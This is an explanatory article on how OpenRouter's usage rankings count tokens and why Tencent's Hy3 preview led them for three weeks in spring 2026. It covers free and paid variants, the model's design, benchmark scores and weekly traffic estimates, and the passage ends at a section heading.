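# Tencent's Hy3 preview at the top of OpenRouter's usage rankings in spring 2026

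## What is OpenRouter, and what does its ranking count?

OpenRouter is an online service that software developers use to send text to AI language models from many companies. It publishes a ranking of those models by how much text each one processes. Hy3 preview, a model from the Chinese technology company Tencent, topped the ranking for three weeks in spring 2026.

The company began in early 2023, on the belief that no single model would be best at every task and that developers would want to access all of them from one place. In May 2026, when it announced new funding in *OpenRouter sammelt in einer von CapitalG angeführten Serie-B-Finanzierungsrunde 113 Millionen US-Dollar ein*, it reported traffic of 25 trillion tokens a week, five times the level of six months before, and described its rankings as a source that investors, researchers and journalists often cite. In August, OpenRouter (2026)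 announced its sale to the payments firm Stripe. It then had 90 staff and processed more than 10 trillion tokens a day for over 10 million developers and companies. Because traffic grew so quickly, token volumes from different months are hard to compare. A model that processed 5 trillion tokens a week had a fifth of OpenRouter's traffic in May and at most a fourteenth in August.

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes. Software called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, some of them whole words and some fragments, before the model processes it. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is that a token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word, so a trillion tokens is about 750 billion words. Input tokens are the text a program sends to a model, and output tokens are the text the model produces in reply.

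### One request, out and back

Most people use language models in a chat window, but programs use an API, an interface through which one piece of software sends requests to another. OpenRouter lets a developer use models from different companies with one account, one key (the password that identifies a paying program) and one bill. Without it, a developer who wants to try models from five companies would normally need five of each.

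Suppose a developer has written a program that summarises customer complaints. For each complaint, the program sends OpenRouter its API key, the name of a model and the text. The developer can try a different model by changing only the name. In June 2026, OpenRouter offered more than 400 models.

OpenRouter then has to find a provider, a company that runs the model on its own hardware. Some models have only one provider, but others have several at different prices. OpenRouter's *Models & Routing*, documentation from May 2026, explains how OpenRouter chooses between them by default. It moves any provider with a significant outage in the last 30 seconds to the back of the queue. It then picks randomly among the cheapest of the rest, with probability proportional to 1/p², where p is the provider's price. In the documentation's example, provider A charges $1 per million tokens, B charges $2 and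 C charges $3, and B has just had an outage. A has a weight of 1 and C a weight of 1/9, so OpenRouter tries A first nine times out of ten. If A fails, it tries C, and then B. For requests that let the model use tools, such as a web search, OpenRouter instead sorts providers by how well they handle tool calls, and considers price only among providers of similar quality.

The provider runs the model and returns the answer with a token count. A sample reply in OpenRouter's *Free Models Router* shows 12 input tokens, 24 output tokens and a cost of $0.001. OpenRouter passes the answer to the program and deducts the cost from credit the developer bought beforehand. It adds no markup to the provider's price and earns its money from a fee on credit purchases, which it put at 5.5% in November 2026.

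OpenRouter also records the time, model and token counts of each request, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It doesn't record the text itself unless the user agrees to share it in return for a 1% discount. The ranking is based on the token counts.

### How OpenRouter adds up the tokens

OpenRouter describes its method in *LLM Rankings*. The wording dates from September 2026 and may be later than the weeks in which Hy3 preview led, but the basic measure is older. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, already defined volume as input plus output tokens.

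OpenRouter adds together each model's input and output tokens. Output includes the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, as Aubakirova and colleagues note, so longer reasoning raises a model's total. OpenRouter groups the tokens by day in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). "Today", "This Week" and "This Month" are totals for the last one, seven and thirty complete days.

OpenRouter's "This Week" figure covers a trailing week, while the weekly totals in the historical data that developers can download run from Monday to Sunday. A "This Week" figure read on a Thursday will therefore match none of those totals. Two claims that a model was "first this week" can differ by a few days' traffic and both be correct.

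OpenRouter also ranks each variant of a model separately. Variants offer the same model on different terms, most importantly free or paid. A model with heavy use of both appears twice, and neither position reflects its total use. Separate entries can change which model ranks first. In OpenRouter's list for usage through 6 September 2026, a newer Tencent model, Hy4 preview, led with 14.7 trillion tokens. Two dated releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model from another Chinese company, ranked fourth and fifth with 12.4 and 5.19 trillion. Counted as one model, they would have ranked first with about 17.6 trillion.

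Before calculating the ranking, OpenRouter removes requests that a user or an app keeps private. According to OpenRouter's *Data API* documentation from July 2026, the public figures omit private models, private endpoints and "zero-data-retention" traffic, meaning requests whose text nobody routinely stores after processing. Companies with confidential material seem most likely to require zero data retention, so the ranking probably understates business use, though outsiders cannot work out by how much.

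### What a high place does not establish

OpenRouter writes that its rankings "measure adoption, not quality", and that separate benchmarks cover accuracy and reasoning ability. The rankings are based on the number of tokens that pass through OpenRouter, not on users, requests or spending, and they exclude the rest of the market. Even within OpenRouter, a higher total does not by itself mean that developers prefer a model for a given task.

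Token counts can be a very poor guide to how many people use a model, as two imaginary models show. Model A has 5,000 users, who each ask ten short questions a day. Each question has 150 tokens and each answer has 250, so the model handles 50,000 requests and 20 million tokens a day.

Model B has one user, a program of the kind known as an agent, which has the model carry out a task over many steps and sends the growing conversation again at each step. Suppose that the agent repairs software. It starts with 20,000 tokens of code and instructions, each step adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, and a repair takes 100 steps. The input for one repair is then

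100 × 20,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 99) = 6,950,000 tokens.

If the model writes 400 tokens at each step, its output adds only 40,000 tokens. Four repairs a day are enough to put model B ahead.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 5,000 people | 1 program |
| Requests a day | 50,000 | 400 |
| Average tokens per request | 400 | 69,900 |
| Tokens a day | 20 million | 28 million |

These numbers are invented, but the proportions are plausible. Aubakirova and colleagues found that by late 2025 the average request on OpenRouter had over 6,000 input tokens and about 400 output tokens, while programming requests routinely exceeded 20,000 input tokens. At those averages, about 94% of the tokens OpenRouter counts are text that programs send to models, and the rest are text that the models write. A model's rank therefore depends more on how much text developers send it than on how much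 it writes.

According to OpenRouter's documentation, its downloadable app ranking lists both requests and tokens, but its daily model ranking lists only tokens. OpenRouter could publish request counts for models too, which would be closer to a count of users.

The ranking also does not measure spending. A free token counts the same as a token from the most expensive model on the site, so a cheap model can process far more tokens than an expensive one and still bring in much less revenue.

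Tokens are not a uniform unit, because each provider reports counts from its own tokenizer. OpenRouter therefore cautions that a token in one provider's row is not directly comparable to a token in another's. Most models cut text into chunks of several characters, but some, such as Google's older PaLM, cut it into single characters, according to OpenRouter's *Models*. By the four-character rule, such a model would show about four times the volume for the same English text. That is an extreme case, and differences between current models are likely to be much smaller. They could change the order of two nearly level models, but they could hardly explain a wide lead.

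OpenRouter's ranking also leaves out requests that don't pass through its servers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell access through their own APIs, and OpenRouter can't count the requests that programs send straight to them. Nor can it count conversations with ChatGPT in a browser, or the use of models that people download and run on their own machines. Developers who have settled on one company's models have a reason to use its API directly, since the token price is the same and there is no fee on credit. OpenRouter is more useful to developers who compare models, switch often or want a backup when a provider fails. Aubakirova and colleagues infer from the rapid rise of new models that OpenRouter's users switch easily and are eager to experiment.

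So the ranking probably gives new and cheap models more weight than they have in the wider market. Aubakirova and colleagues call the platform representative of large-scale use. But three of the five authors worked at OpenRouter and the other two at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in it, so the narrower description on the ranking page is safer to rely on.

### Free variants and their limits

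A developer calls a free variant by adding ":free" to the model's name, as OpenRouter's *Free Variant* explains. OpenRouter then handles the request as usual but deducts nothing from the developer's credit. The free variant can have different providers from the paid one and a different limit on conversation length.

What keeps free use in check is a cap on requests. In a help article of June 2026, OpenRouter gives these limits for each account:

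- 20 requests a minute in every case
- 50 requests a day for an account that has bought less than $10 of credit
- 1,000 requests a day once it has bought $10 of credit, even if the balance later falls below that

Failed attempts count towards the daily limit, and a busy provider may reject requests before the user reaches it. OpenRouter says that opening more accounts does not raise the limit. It sets no such limit on paid variants, although their providers may.

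The limits apply to requests, not tokens, so they are much looser for some users than for others. Fifty requests a day is plenty for a person with short questions, but the software-repair agent from the example needs 100 for a single task and would reach the limit halfway through. If its user had $10 of credit, which they would never have to spend, the agent could complete ten repairs a day and use 70 million tokens for free.

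An account that makes all 1,000 of its free daily requests uses about 45 million tokens a week, assuming 6,400 tokens per request, the average in late 2025. At that rate, one trillion free tokens a week would take roughly 22,000 accounts. It would take about 2,000 if requests were as long as the agent's, and nearly 450,000 if requests were of average length but each account had only 50 a day.

Free variants can reach the top ten. In the September 2026 ranking, those of MiniMax M3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra were sixth and eighth, with 5.02 and 3.64 trillion tokens. OpenRouter doesn't adjust that list for price, but researchers sometimes take price into account. Aubakirova and colleagues left xAI, the maker of the Grok models, out of a chart of programming traffic because it had temporarily offered its model for free.

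The account calculation assumes that the free limits applied to everyone, but they may not have. OpenRouter's documentation from December 2026 refers to accounts and endpoints that are exempt from these limits. If a giveaway ran on an exempt endpoint, far fewer accounts could have produced the same volume.

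## What kind of model is Hy3 preview?

Hy3 preview is a text-only language model that Tencent released on 23 April 2026 as an early version of Hy3, which it finished in July. "Hy" is short for Hunyuan, the name of Tencent's family of models in China. In *TCEHY Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company aimed to build a solid, cost-efficient model for many uses, rather than the most capable model in the world, and to reduce the risk of building larger ones.

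### A new team at Tencent

Tencent is best known for video games and the messaging app WeChat, and its AI chatbot, Yuanbao, was well behind those of its Chinese rivals. Yuanbao had 57 million monthly users, while ByteDance's Doubao had 345 million and Alibaba's Qianwen 166 million, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Unveils New AI Model to Close Gap With Rivals* (2026). Yuanbao had also relied on a DeepSeek model, which Hy3 preview replaced.

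In December 2025 Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist. Bloomberg Law's *Tencent Unveils AI Model in High-Stakes Test for OpenAI Hire* (2026) treated the release as the first big test of that appointment. Lau said that Tencent had completely overhauled the team that builds its models. Tencent then rebuilt its training systems, starting in February according to its announcement of Hy3 preview (Tencent, 2026). It rebuilt the systems for both pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

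Huang (2026) reported in *Tencent Hy3 Preview Launches, Report Card Released After Yao Shunyu's Join* that Tencent began training Hy3 preview at the end of January and launched it less than three months later. If both dates are right, Tencent was still rebuilding its training systems when it started to train the model.

Tencent immediately put Hy3 preview into its own products. The announcement named eight, including the messaging app QQ, Yuanbao, and two agents, CodeBuddy for programmers and WorkBuddy for office tasks. On the earnings call in May, Lau put the number at 131. OpenRouter's figures probably don't include that use, since Tencent can run the model itself and has no obvious reason to send its products' requests through an intermediary.

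Yao said the early release would let Tencent gather feedback from users and the wider community before the official version. So Tencent had reason to want many outside users quickly, and it offered the model free on OpenRouter for two weeks.

### 295 billion parameters, 21 billion at a time

A model's parameters are the numbers that it learns in training and then uses to process text. Hy3 preview has 295 billion of them but uses only about 21 billion for any one token. It can do this because it is a mixture of experts, a design in which only a few of many sub-networks, the "experts", work on each token. The details in Tencent's model card, the technical description published with the model, make it possible to follow a token through:

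1. The model converts the token into a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. The list passes through 80 layers, one after another. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens in the conversation.
3. A small component, the router, then scores 192 experts for this particular token and sends the list to the best eight. The layer combines their results, and the other 184 experts do nothing.
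4. After the last layer, the model gives a score to each of the 120,832 tokens in its vocabulary and picks the next token from the likely ones.

Hy3 preview uses about 4% of its experts (8 of 192) for each token, but about 7% of its parameters (21 billion of 295 billion). The share of parameters is higher because some parts of the model, such as attention, work on every token.

The design reduces the computation needed for each token. As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter to process a token, plus some extra for attention in long conversations. For Hy3 preview, that is about 42 billion operations. A model that used all 295 billion parameters for every token would need 590 billion, 14 times as many. The reduction applies to tokens the model reads as well as those it writes, which matters on OpenRouter, where most traffic is input.

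All 192 experts in each layer that uses them have to stay in memory, because the next token may need a different eight. At two bytes per parameter, the whole model takes up almost 600 gigabytes (GB). Willison (2026), in *tencent/Hy3*, gives 598 GB for the finished Hy3, which has the same number of parameters, and 300 GB for a compressed version.

Conversations take up memory too. So that it needn't process the whole conversation again for each new token, the model stores some intermediate results for every token it has already read. From the dimensions in the model card, and again at two bytes per number, the amount for each token is

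2 × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes.

The initial 2 counts the two lists the model stores, known as keys and values. Tencent made groups of eight attention heads share their keys and values, so the calculation has an 8 instead of a 64. A conversation of the maximum length still needs about 86 GB.

Tencent recommends running the model on eight graphics processors with large memories. Eight processors with 80 GB each, a common size, could hold the uncompressed model, but only about 40 GB of their combined 640 GB would be left, less than half of what one full-length conversation needs.

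So Hy3 preview is cheap to run only for a company with plenty of traffic. The hardware has to hold the entire model however many people are using it, and a busy provider can spread that cost over many requests. Most developers can't, so they have a good reason to use the model through an API.

Hy3 preview has an extra layer, with 3.8 billion parameters of its own, that makes it write faster. A language model usually needs one full pass through its layers for every token it writes. After each pass, Hy3 preview's extra layer predicts one token further ahead, and the next pass checks that prediction while it computes what follows. If the prediction is right, that pass yields two tokens instead of one; otherwise the model discards the prediction and loses little time.

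Tencent reported a 40% gain in efficiency from all its changes to the model and the software that runs it, but didn't say what it was comparing against. It also reported that CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy took 47% less time to complete a response with Hy3 preview.

Hy3 preview has 21 billion active parameters, according to Tencent's model card and *Hy3-preview*, a profile by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. A Japanese report gave the number as 12 billion, perhaps by swapping the digits.

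Huang reports that Tencent chose about 300 billion parameters because it considered that size the best balance between ability and efficiency, and believed that doubling the investment beyond it often improved results by only a few percentage points. Tencent was already developing larger models, so it must still have seen some value in greater size. Its argument makes more sense as one about what was worth paying for in everyday products.

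The model's context, the most text it can handle in one request, is 262,144 tokens (256K), or nearly 200,000 English words. Agents need a long context because their conversations keep growing. Tencent says that Hy3 preview has carried out agent tasks of up to 495 steps. Keeping the whole conversation from a task that long would leave only about 530 tokens per step on average, so agents on very long tasks probably have to shorten or summarise what came before.

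### A reasoning model with the reasoning turned off

Developers can set how much Hy3 preview reasons before it answers by choosing "no_think", "low" or "high". With "no_think", the model answers directly. Tencent recommends "high" for complex tasks such as mathematics and coding. The default in Tencent's instructions is "no_think", as it already was in the version of the model card online on 29 April, in the model's first week.

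Most of the early users on OpenRouter seem to have left reasoning off. OpenRouter's *Tencent* (2026), the page for the free variant, showed one day of traffic when an archive stored it on 28 April:

| | Tokens in one day | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 160 billion | 97.5% |
| Output | 4.1 billion | 2.5% |
| Reasoning (part of output) | 19.6 million | 0.01% |

Reasoning therefore made up about 0.5% of the output. A model that reasons at length can easily write more reasoning than answer, so very few requests can have involved much reasoning. If each request with reasoning produced 1,000 reasoning tokens, 19,600 requests would account for the total. The free variant handled about 26 million requests that day if they were of average length for OpenRouter in late 2025, or about 2.3 million if they were as long as those of the software-repair agent in the earlier example. In either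 case, fewer than one request in a hundred would have used reasoning.

It is less clear why. Developers may have turned reasoning off to get faster answers, which makes sense for an agent that waits for the model hundreds of times in one task. They may also have left the setting at its default, or used an app that chose for them. The count could also be too low if the provider didn't always report reasoning separately from the rest of the output.

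That last possibility makes little difference to the ranking, because all output, including any reasoning that the provider failed to label, was only 2.5% of the traffic. If this day was typical, Hy3 preview did not reach the top by writing long chains of reasoning. It processed 39 input tokens for every output token, compared with about 15 for the average request on OpenRouter in late 2025. Agents with long conversations would produce that pattern, but so would programs that summarise long documents.

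### How good was it?

Tencent published high scores for Hy3 preview on several well-known tests. Artificial Analysis ran its own tests with reasoning on and off. OpenRouter's *Tencent*, the page for the paid variant, lists both sets of results. All scores in the table are percentages.

| Test | What the model has to do | Tencent | Artificial Analysis, reasoning on | Artificial Analysis, reasoning off |
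|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported problems in real software projects | 74.4 | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete computer tasks by typing commands | 54.4 | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | The same, on a selection of difficult tasks | – | 34.1 | 31.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in science | 87.2 | 86.7 | 73.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard expert-written questions in many subjects | – | 27.8 | 7.0 |
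| AA-LCR | Answer questions that draw on several long documents | – | 64.7 | 42.0 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Solve a simulated phone customer's problem, using tools | – | 92.7 | 67.5 |

GPQA Diamond is the only test in the table with results from both Tencent and Artificial Analysis. Tencent's score is within a point of what Artificial Analysis measured with reasoning on, so Tencent doesn't seem to have exaggerated, but it almost certainly tested the model with reasoning on too. Developers on OpenRouter mostly used it with reasoning off, so the last column is a better guide to the performance they got.

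Turning off reasoning hurt the model more on some tasks than on others. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell by three quarters, while its score on Terminal-Bench Hard fell by only 2.3 points, which could be chance. A developer whose agent wrote code and ran commands might have noticed little difference. But reasoning can still matter for agents, since the model lost 25 points on τ²-Bench Telecom, where it also acts as one.

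Developers who looked up the model in its first week would have seen different scores. Dataconomy's *Hy3-preview (Reasoning)* (2026), which copied Artificial Analysis's data on 28 April, lists 25.5% for Humanity's Last Exam and 54.7% for the long-document test. Artificial Analysis now uses a revised version of the long-document test, which may explain why that score has risen ten points.

Compared with other models of spring 2026, Hy3 preview was good but not outstanding. Design for Online's *Tencent*, an entry in an online model directory, ranked it 83rd of 371 for general intelligence, 70th of 308 for coding and 86th of 283 for agent tasks. The directory took its data from Artificial Analysis and used an overall score of 33.7, apparently the result with reasoning off. With reasoning on, the model scored 41.9, which would have ranked it higher. Many of the 371 models were old by then, so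 83rd place means there were many better ones to choose from.

Tencent's claims for Hy3 preview were narrower than its scores might suggest. In *Significant Progress in Hy Capabilities and Productivity AI Agents* (2026), Tencent's chief executive, Ma Huateng, called the model a leader "in its parameter size class", that is, among models of similar size. Tencent also said it had moved away from public benchmarks because companies can tune their models to do well on them. It built more than 50 tests of its own instead. Huang reports that Hy3 preview won about 55% of blind comparisons by users, a modest lead that is hard to interpret without knowing which model it was compared with.

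The model card compares Hy3 preview with named rivals only at an earlier stage, after pre-training and before the training that turns a model into a useful assistant. At that stage it scored 76.3 on MATH, a set of competition problems, ahead of the 71.2 of Kimi K2, a Chinese model with more than three times as many parameters. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it scored 26.5 to Kimi K2's 34.4, which is roughly what one would expect because smaller models tend to store fewer facts. The comparison suggests that Tencent had trained the model efficiently. It is of little use for judging Hy3 preview against its competition in April 2026, because the three rivals, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.5, all came out in 2025 or earlier.

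Quality may have been necessary for Hy3 preview's success, since few developers would give long tasks to a model that kept failing at them, even for free. But dozens of models with better test scores had less traffic, so quality can't be the main reason Hy3 preview came first.

### A licence with borders

Hy3 preview is more accurately described as "open weights" than as "open source", the term Tencent uses. Anyone can download the parameters from sites such as Hugging Face, but the Tencent Hy Community License Agreement limits what they may do with them. Artificial Analysis summarises the licence as allowing commercial use "with restrictions".

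The licence's most important restriction is that it reportedly excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. This would be consistent with Tencent's licence for its image generator, Hunyuan Image 3.0, which excluded the same places and included a special clause for companies with more than 100 million users (Tencent, 2025). When the finished Hy3 came out, a user thanked Tencent on its Hugging Face page, "as a person in the EU", for removing the block, which is some evidence that the preview had excluded the EU.

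The exclusion mattered most to companies that might have wanted to run the model. A hosting company in Paris or Seoul could not have relied on the licence to offer Hy3 preview to its customers, which may be one reason OpenRouter lists only one provider for it. It is less clear whether the exclusion also applied to a developer in Berlin who only sent requests to the API. In July, Tencent released the finished model without the exclusion, under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use anywhere.

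## How long was Hy3 preview first, and how much of its traffic was free?

Hy3 preview was the most used model on OpenRouter for three weeks, from Monday 27 April to Sunday 17 May 2026. Developers could use it free through 8 May and had to pay after that, so it was free for the first twelve days and paid for the last nine. About 61% of the tokens it processed in those three weeks were free. This is an estimate because the paid variant's volume for its first few days has to be worked out from other figures.

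Most of the weekly counts come from National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper that calculates them from OpenRouter's data and publishes them on Mondays. Other outlets reprint them. In the table, T means trillion tokens, and "about" marks a figure calculated from the following week's count and its percentage change.

| Week | Hy3 preview | Rank | All of OpenRouter | Share | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
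| 20–26 April (from 23 April) | about 0.34T | – | about 22.0T | 1.5% | Free |
| 27 April–3 May | 3.03T | 1 | 23.9T | 12.7% | Free |
| 4–10 May | 2.68T | 1 | 25.7T | 10.4% | Free |
| 11–17 May | about 2.65T | 1 | about 26.9T | 9.8% | Paid |
| 18–24 May | 3.07T | 2 | 28.9T | 10.6% | Paid |
| 25–31 May | about 3.03T | 2 | about 31.8T | 9.5% | Paid |
| 1–7 June | 2.94T | 2 | 36.1T | 8.1% | Paid |
| 8–14 June | 4.14T | 3 | 44.6T | 9.3% | Paid |
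| 15–21 June | 3.63T | 4 | 46.7T | 7.8% | Paid |

The derived figures take one step of arithmetic. *中国AI大模型调用量连续6周领跑！全球前5中占4席，DeepSeek稳居第1；Claude跌出前5* (宋, 2026) reported 2.94T for the week of 1 June, 3% less than the week before, so the volume for the week of 25 May was 2.94 ÷ 0.97, or 3.03T. The newspaper rounds its percentages for individual models to whole numbers, so a volume of this size could be off by about 0.02T.

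Each row covers only one of the model's two entries. This matters most in the week of 4 May, when the free variant processed 2.68T tokens and the paid variant, which opened that Friday, added roughly 0.85T by Sunday. Together they processed about 3.5T, almost 14% of OpenRouter's traffic. This was the model's highest share in any of these weeks, although in the table alone it appears to be already declining.

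### Three weeks ahead, then a close second

Hy3 preview took first place by a wide margin. The Hong Kong news agency 經濟通 reported in *【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量再超美國，騰訊混元Hy3 preview登頂* (2026) that the free variant processed 3.03T tokens in the week of 27 April, 799% more than the week before. The increase was so large partly because the model had been available for only four days of the previous week. But average daily usage also rose about fivefold, from 0.08T to 0.43T tokens, so most of the growth came from heavier daily use.

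The runner-up was Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model. 經濟通 gave it 1.28T for the week of 27 April, which is probably too low. In *單週狂飆7.5%！全球AI大模型調用量連三週走漲 騰訊這款模型蟬聯冠軍 中國規模是美國2.11倍*, 陳 gave it 1.61T for the week of 4 May and described that as a fall of 11%, which implies 1.81T the week before. Hy3 preview was two thirds ahead of even that higher figure, and it was two thirds ahead again in the week of 4 May, with 2.68T to Kimi's 1.61T.

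Hy3 preview rose 210% and took first place in the week of 11 May, according to the headline of a National Business Daily story of 18 May. The headline appears among the related articles under 宋 (2026), *18.81万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续八周领跑*. The Taiwanese report 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek詞元使用量冠全球 陸Token整體用量連四周超美* (2026) gives Hy3 preview 3.07T tokens for 18–24 May, an increase of 16%, which implies about 2.65T the week before. By the same method, DeepSeek V4 Flash had about 2.07T in the week of 11 May, so Hy3 preview led it by 28%.

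DeepSeek V4 Flash, which could be cheaper once discounts for cached text are counted, overtook Hy3 preview for first place in the week of 18 May. Its usage grew by 66% in seven days, to 3.43T tokens. Hy3 preview's usage also grew, but by only 16%.

Hy3 preview nearly regained first place in the week of 25 May, when it had about 3.03T tokens. DeepSeek V4 Flash had about 3.10T that week, calculated from 宋's report that it rose 19% to 3.69T in the week of 1 June. The 2% gap was small enough that a few large users could have closed it.

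In June Hy3 preview faced competition from more models. MiniMax M3 processed 2.5T tokens in the week of 1 June, shortly after its release. Hy3 preview had its busiest week yet on 8–14 June but fell to third. 东方财富网's *18.42万亿Token！中国AI大模型周调用量连续七周领跑* (2026), a reprint of National Business Daily's count, lists DeepSeek V4 Flash at 4.41T, MiniMax M3 at 4.32T and Hy3 preview at 4.14T. A week later Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 had also passed Hy3 preview, which was outside the top three for the first time in almost two months.

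### The free period ran from 23 April to 8 May

Tencent's limited free trial of the model on OpenRouter began with its release, according to a 7 May statement by the head of the company's Hunyuan team, quoted in Zhitong Finance's *Tencent Mix Yuan* (2026). OpenRouter gives the release date as 22 April, and Tencent gives it as 23 April. Both can be right, because 23 April begins in China at 4 p.m. UTC on 22 April.

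An archived copy of OpenRouter's page for the free variant from 28 April has the notice "Going away May 8, 2026", so developers who read the page in the model's first week knew when the free offer would end. Some may have hurried to use the model while it was free. Others may have built it into a product, expecting to pay from 8 May.

The free variant seems to have stayed open through most or all of 8 May, and the switch to the paid variant probably happened that day. OpenRouter's usage chart for the paid variant starts on 8 May, and Tencent began counting paid use separately on 9 May.

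Hy3 preview was free by 28 April at the latest, and the free variant had processed more than 3 trillion tokens by 3 May. Tencent ended the free offer nine days before the model's three weeks in first place were over, so the third week depended entirely on paid traffic. A Japanese report is therefore wrong that the offer began on 6 May and that it covered all three weeks.

### Why Tencent reported 3.66T and not 3.03T

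Tencent reported on 7 May that Hy3 preview had processed 3.66T tokens on OpenRouter in the past week, a fifth more than National Business Daily's figure of 3.03T. The share was also higher, at 15.4% of OpenRouter's traffic on 6 May compared with 12.7% in the table.

The difference comes from the choice of days. National Business Daily counted from Monday 27 April to Sunday 3 May. Tencent seems to have used OpenRouter's trailing "This Week" figure, which on 6 May ran from 29 April to 5 May. Five days are in both counts, and the rest differ:

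- National Business Daily's count includes 27 and 28 April.
- Tencent's count includes 4 and 5 May.

For both totals to be correct, 4 and 5 May must have had 0.63T more traffic than 27 and 28 April, or about 0.3T more per day.

That is plausible, because use of the model was growing very quickly. The OpenRouter page stored on 28 April showed 0.164T for one day. Tencent's count of 3.66T over seven days averages 0.52T a day, which is 0.36T more. If Tencent took its figure on 7 May instead, the window moves by a day and the explanation still works. The share also fits, because if 3.66T was 15.4% of all traffic, OpenRouter's total was 23.8T, almost exactly the 23.9T that National Business Daily reported for the week of 27 April.

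The calendar weeks are better for following the model over time, since they don't overlap and the other counts use them. But they make its last free week, the week of 4 May, look weaker than it was, because the free variant was available for only about five days. Its volume fell 12% that week, from 3.03T to 2.68T, but its daily average rose from 0.43T to 0.54T, so free use was at or near its peak when the offer ended.

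Tencent's statement also reported a tenfold increase in total token volume from its previous model, Hy2, to Hy3 preview. In Tencent's own agents, including CodeBuddy and WorkBuddy, the increase was more than 16.5-fold. These figures describe Tencent's move of its own products to a new model and don't measure growth on OpenRouter.

### What Tencent told its investors

On 13 May, Martin Lau of Tencent told investors that Hy3 preview had ranked first on OpenRouter since 28 April and had kept its lead after the free period ended on 8 May. In the accompanying results slides, Tencent (2026) compared the ten most used models by total volume from 23 April to 12 May. Hy3 preview had 7.7 trillion tokens, Kimi K2.6 had 5.0 trillion and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 4.0 trillion.

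The 28 April date probably refers to OpenRouter's daily ranking. Hy3 preview had processed about 0.34T tokens by the end of 26 April, and at the rates above it is very unlikely to have passed 1T two days later. Kimi K2.6 processed at least 1.1T in the week of 20 April. So Hy3 preview could have ranked first for the day on 28 April, but almost certainly not for the previous seven days.

The evidence for Lau's statement about the lead was weaker than a listener might have assumed. He spoke five days after the free period ended, and Tencent's count included only four full days of paid use. Tencent also combined the free and paid variants, which OpenRouter ranks separately.

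During the changeover, the seven days to 12 May still included three days of the free variant's traffic, worth about 1.6T tokens at its recent rate. The paid variant had also reached about 1.6T. Kimi K2.6 had processed 1.61T in the week of 4 May, so the three entries may have been almost level on OpenRouter's own weekly list, although Hy3 preview's two variants together had about twice Kimi's volume.

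The next count supported Lau. The paid variant ranked first in the week of 11 May, without counting free traffic. But the lead he described to investors that Wednesday lasted only until about the end of the week.

### About three fifths of the traffic was free

The free share of traffic over the three weeks can be calculated from National Business Daily's counts for the free variant, Tencent's total of 7.7T, and the 210% rise in the 18 May headline.

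Tencent's total includes all use from 23 April to 12 May, free and paid. The free part was

0.34 + 3.03 + 2.68 = 6.05T,

so the paid variant must have processed the other 1.65T by 12 May.

Let P be the paid volume from 8 to 10 May. If it rose 210% the following week, that week's volume was 3.1 × P. Tencent's total includes two of the week's seven days, 11 and 12 May. Assuming that traffic was even across the week,

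P + 2/7 × 3.1 × P = 1.65T.

This gives P = 0.875T, and a volume for the week of 11 May of 3.1 × 0.875 = 2.71T. The rest is addition:

| | Free | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April–3 May | 3.03T | – |
| 4–10 May | 2.68T | 0.875T |
| 11–17 May | – | 2.71T |
| Total | 5.71T | 3.59T |

The free share was therefore 5.71 ÷ 9.30, or 61%.

As a check, the following week's count implies 2.65T for the week of 11 May, as in the main table, without using Tencent's total or the 210% rise. This is only 0.06T below the 2.71T calculated here. Using 2.65T instead, and reducing P in proportion, gives a free share of 62%.

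The calculation assumes that the 210% rise was the paid variant's, which it almost certainly was. If the free variant had grown by 210% from 2.68T, it would have reached 8.3T, nearly a third of OpenRouter's traffic, in a week when it was no longer available. The headlines also support this reading. On 11 May, National Business Daily wrote that "Hy3 preview (free)" had kept first place. On 18 May it left out "(free)" and wrote that the model had climbed to the top, which fits a new entry.

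Some reports have confused the start date of Tencent's count. For example, ciw.news' *Hy3 tops OpenRouter as Tencent's AI architecture starts to deliver* (2026) gives 28 April in its summary and 23 April in the text below. If 28 April were right, about 0.5T of early free use would fall outside the 7.7T, and more of that total would have to be paid:

1. The free part of Tencent's count would be about 5.55T, leaving 2.15T of paid use by 12 May.
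2. P would then be 1.14T, and the volume for the week of 11 May would be 3.53T.
3. The three weeks would add up to 10.38T, of which 5.71T, or 55%, was free.

But the note on Tencent's slide gives the date as 23 April. The later date also conflicts with the count for the week of 18 May, because a change from 3.53T to 3.07T would be a 13% fall, and the reported change was a 16% rise. The 61% estimate is better.

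Free traffic matters much less over a longer period. Hy3 preview processed about 26 trillion tokens from its release to 21 June, and less than a quarter of them were free.

### A 210% rise from a three-day base

Most of the 210% rise in the first week after the free trial comes from comparing periods of different lengths, not from a rush of paying customers. The paid variant opened on Friday 8 May, so its first "week" was at most three days long, and the headline compared those three days with a full seven.

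If a model launches on a Friday morning and processes the same number of tokens every day, its volume will rise 133% from its opening weekend to its first full week, because the first period has three days and the second has seven. If it launches at the very end of Friday, the first period has only two days and the rise will be 250%.

Hy3 preview averaged 0.39T a day in the week of 11 May (2.71T ÷ 7). If the paid variant was open for all of 8 May, it averaged 0.29T a day over its first three days, and daily use then grew by about a third. If it opened so late that only Saturday and Sunday counted, it averaged 0.44T a day, and daily use then fell by about a tenth. The true change was probably between the two. A weekend is also a poor base for comparison because business use may be lower then.

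### What changed when developers had to pay

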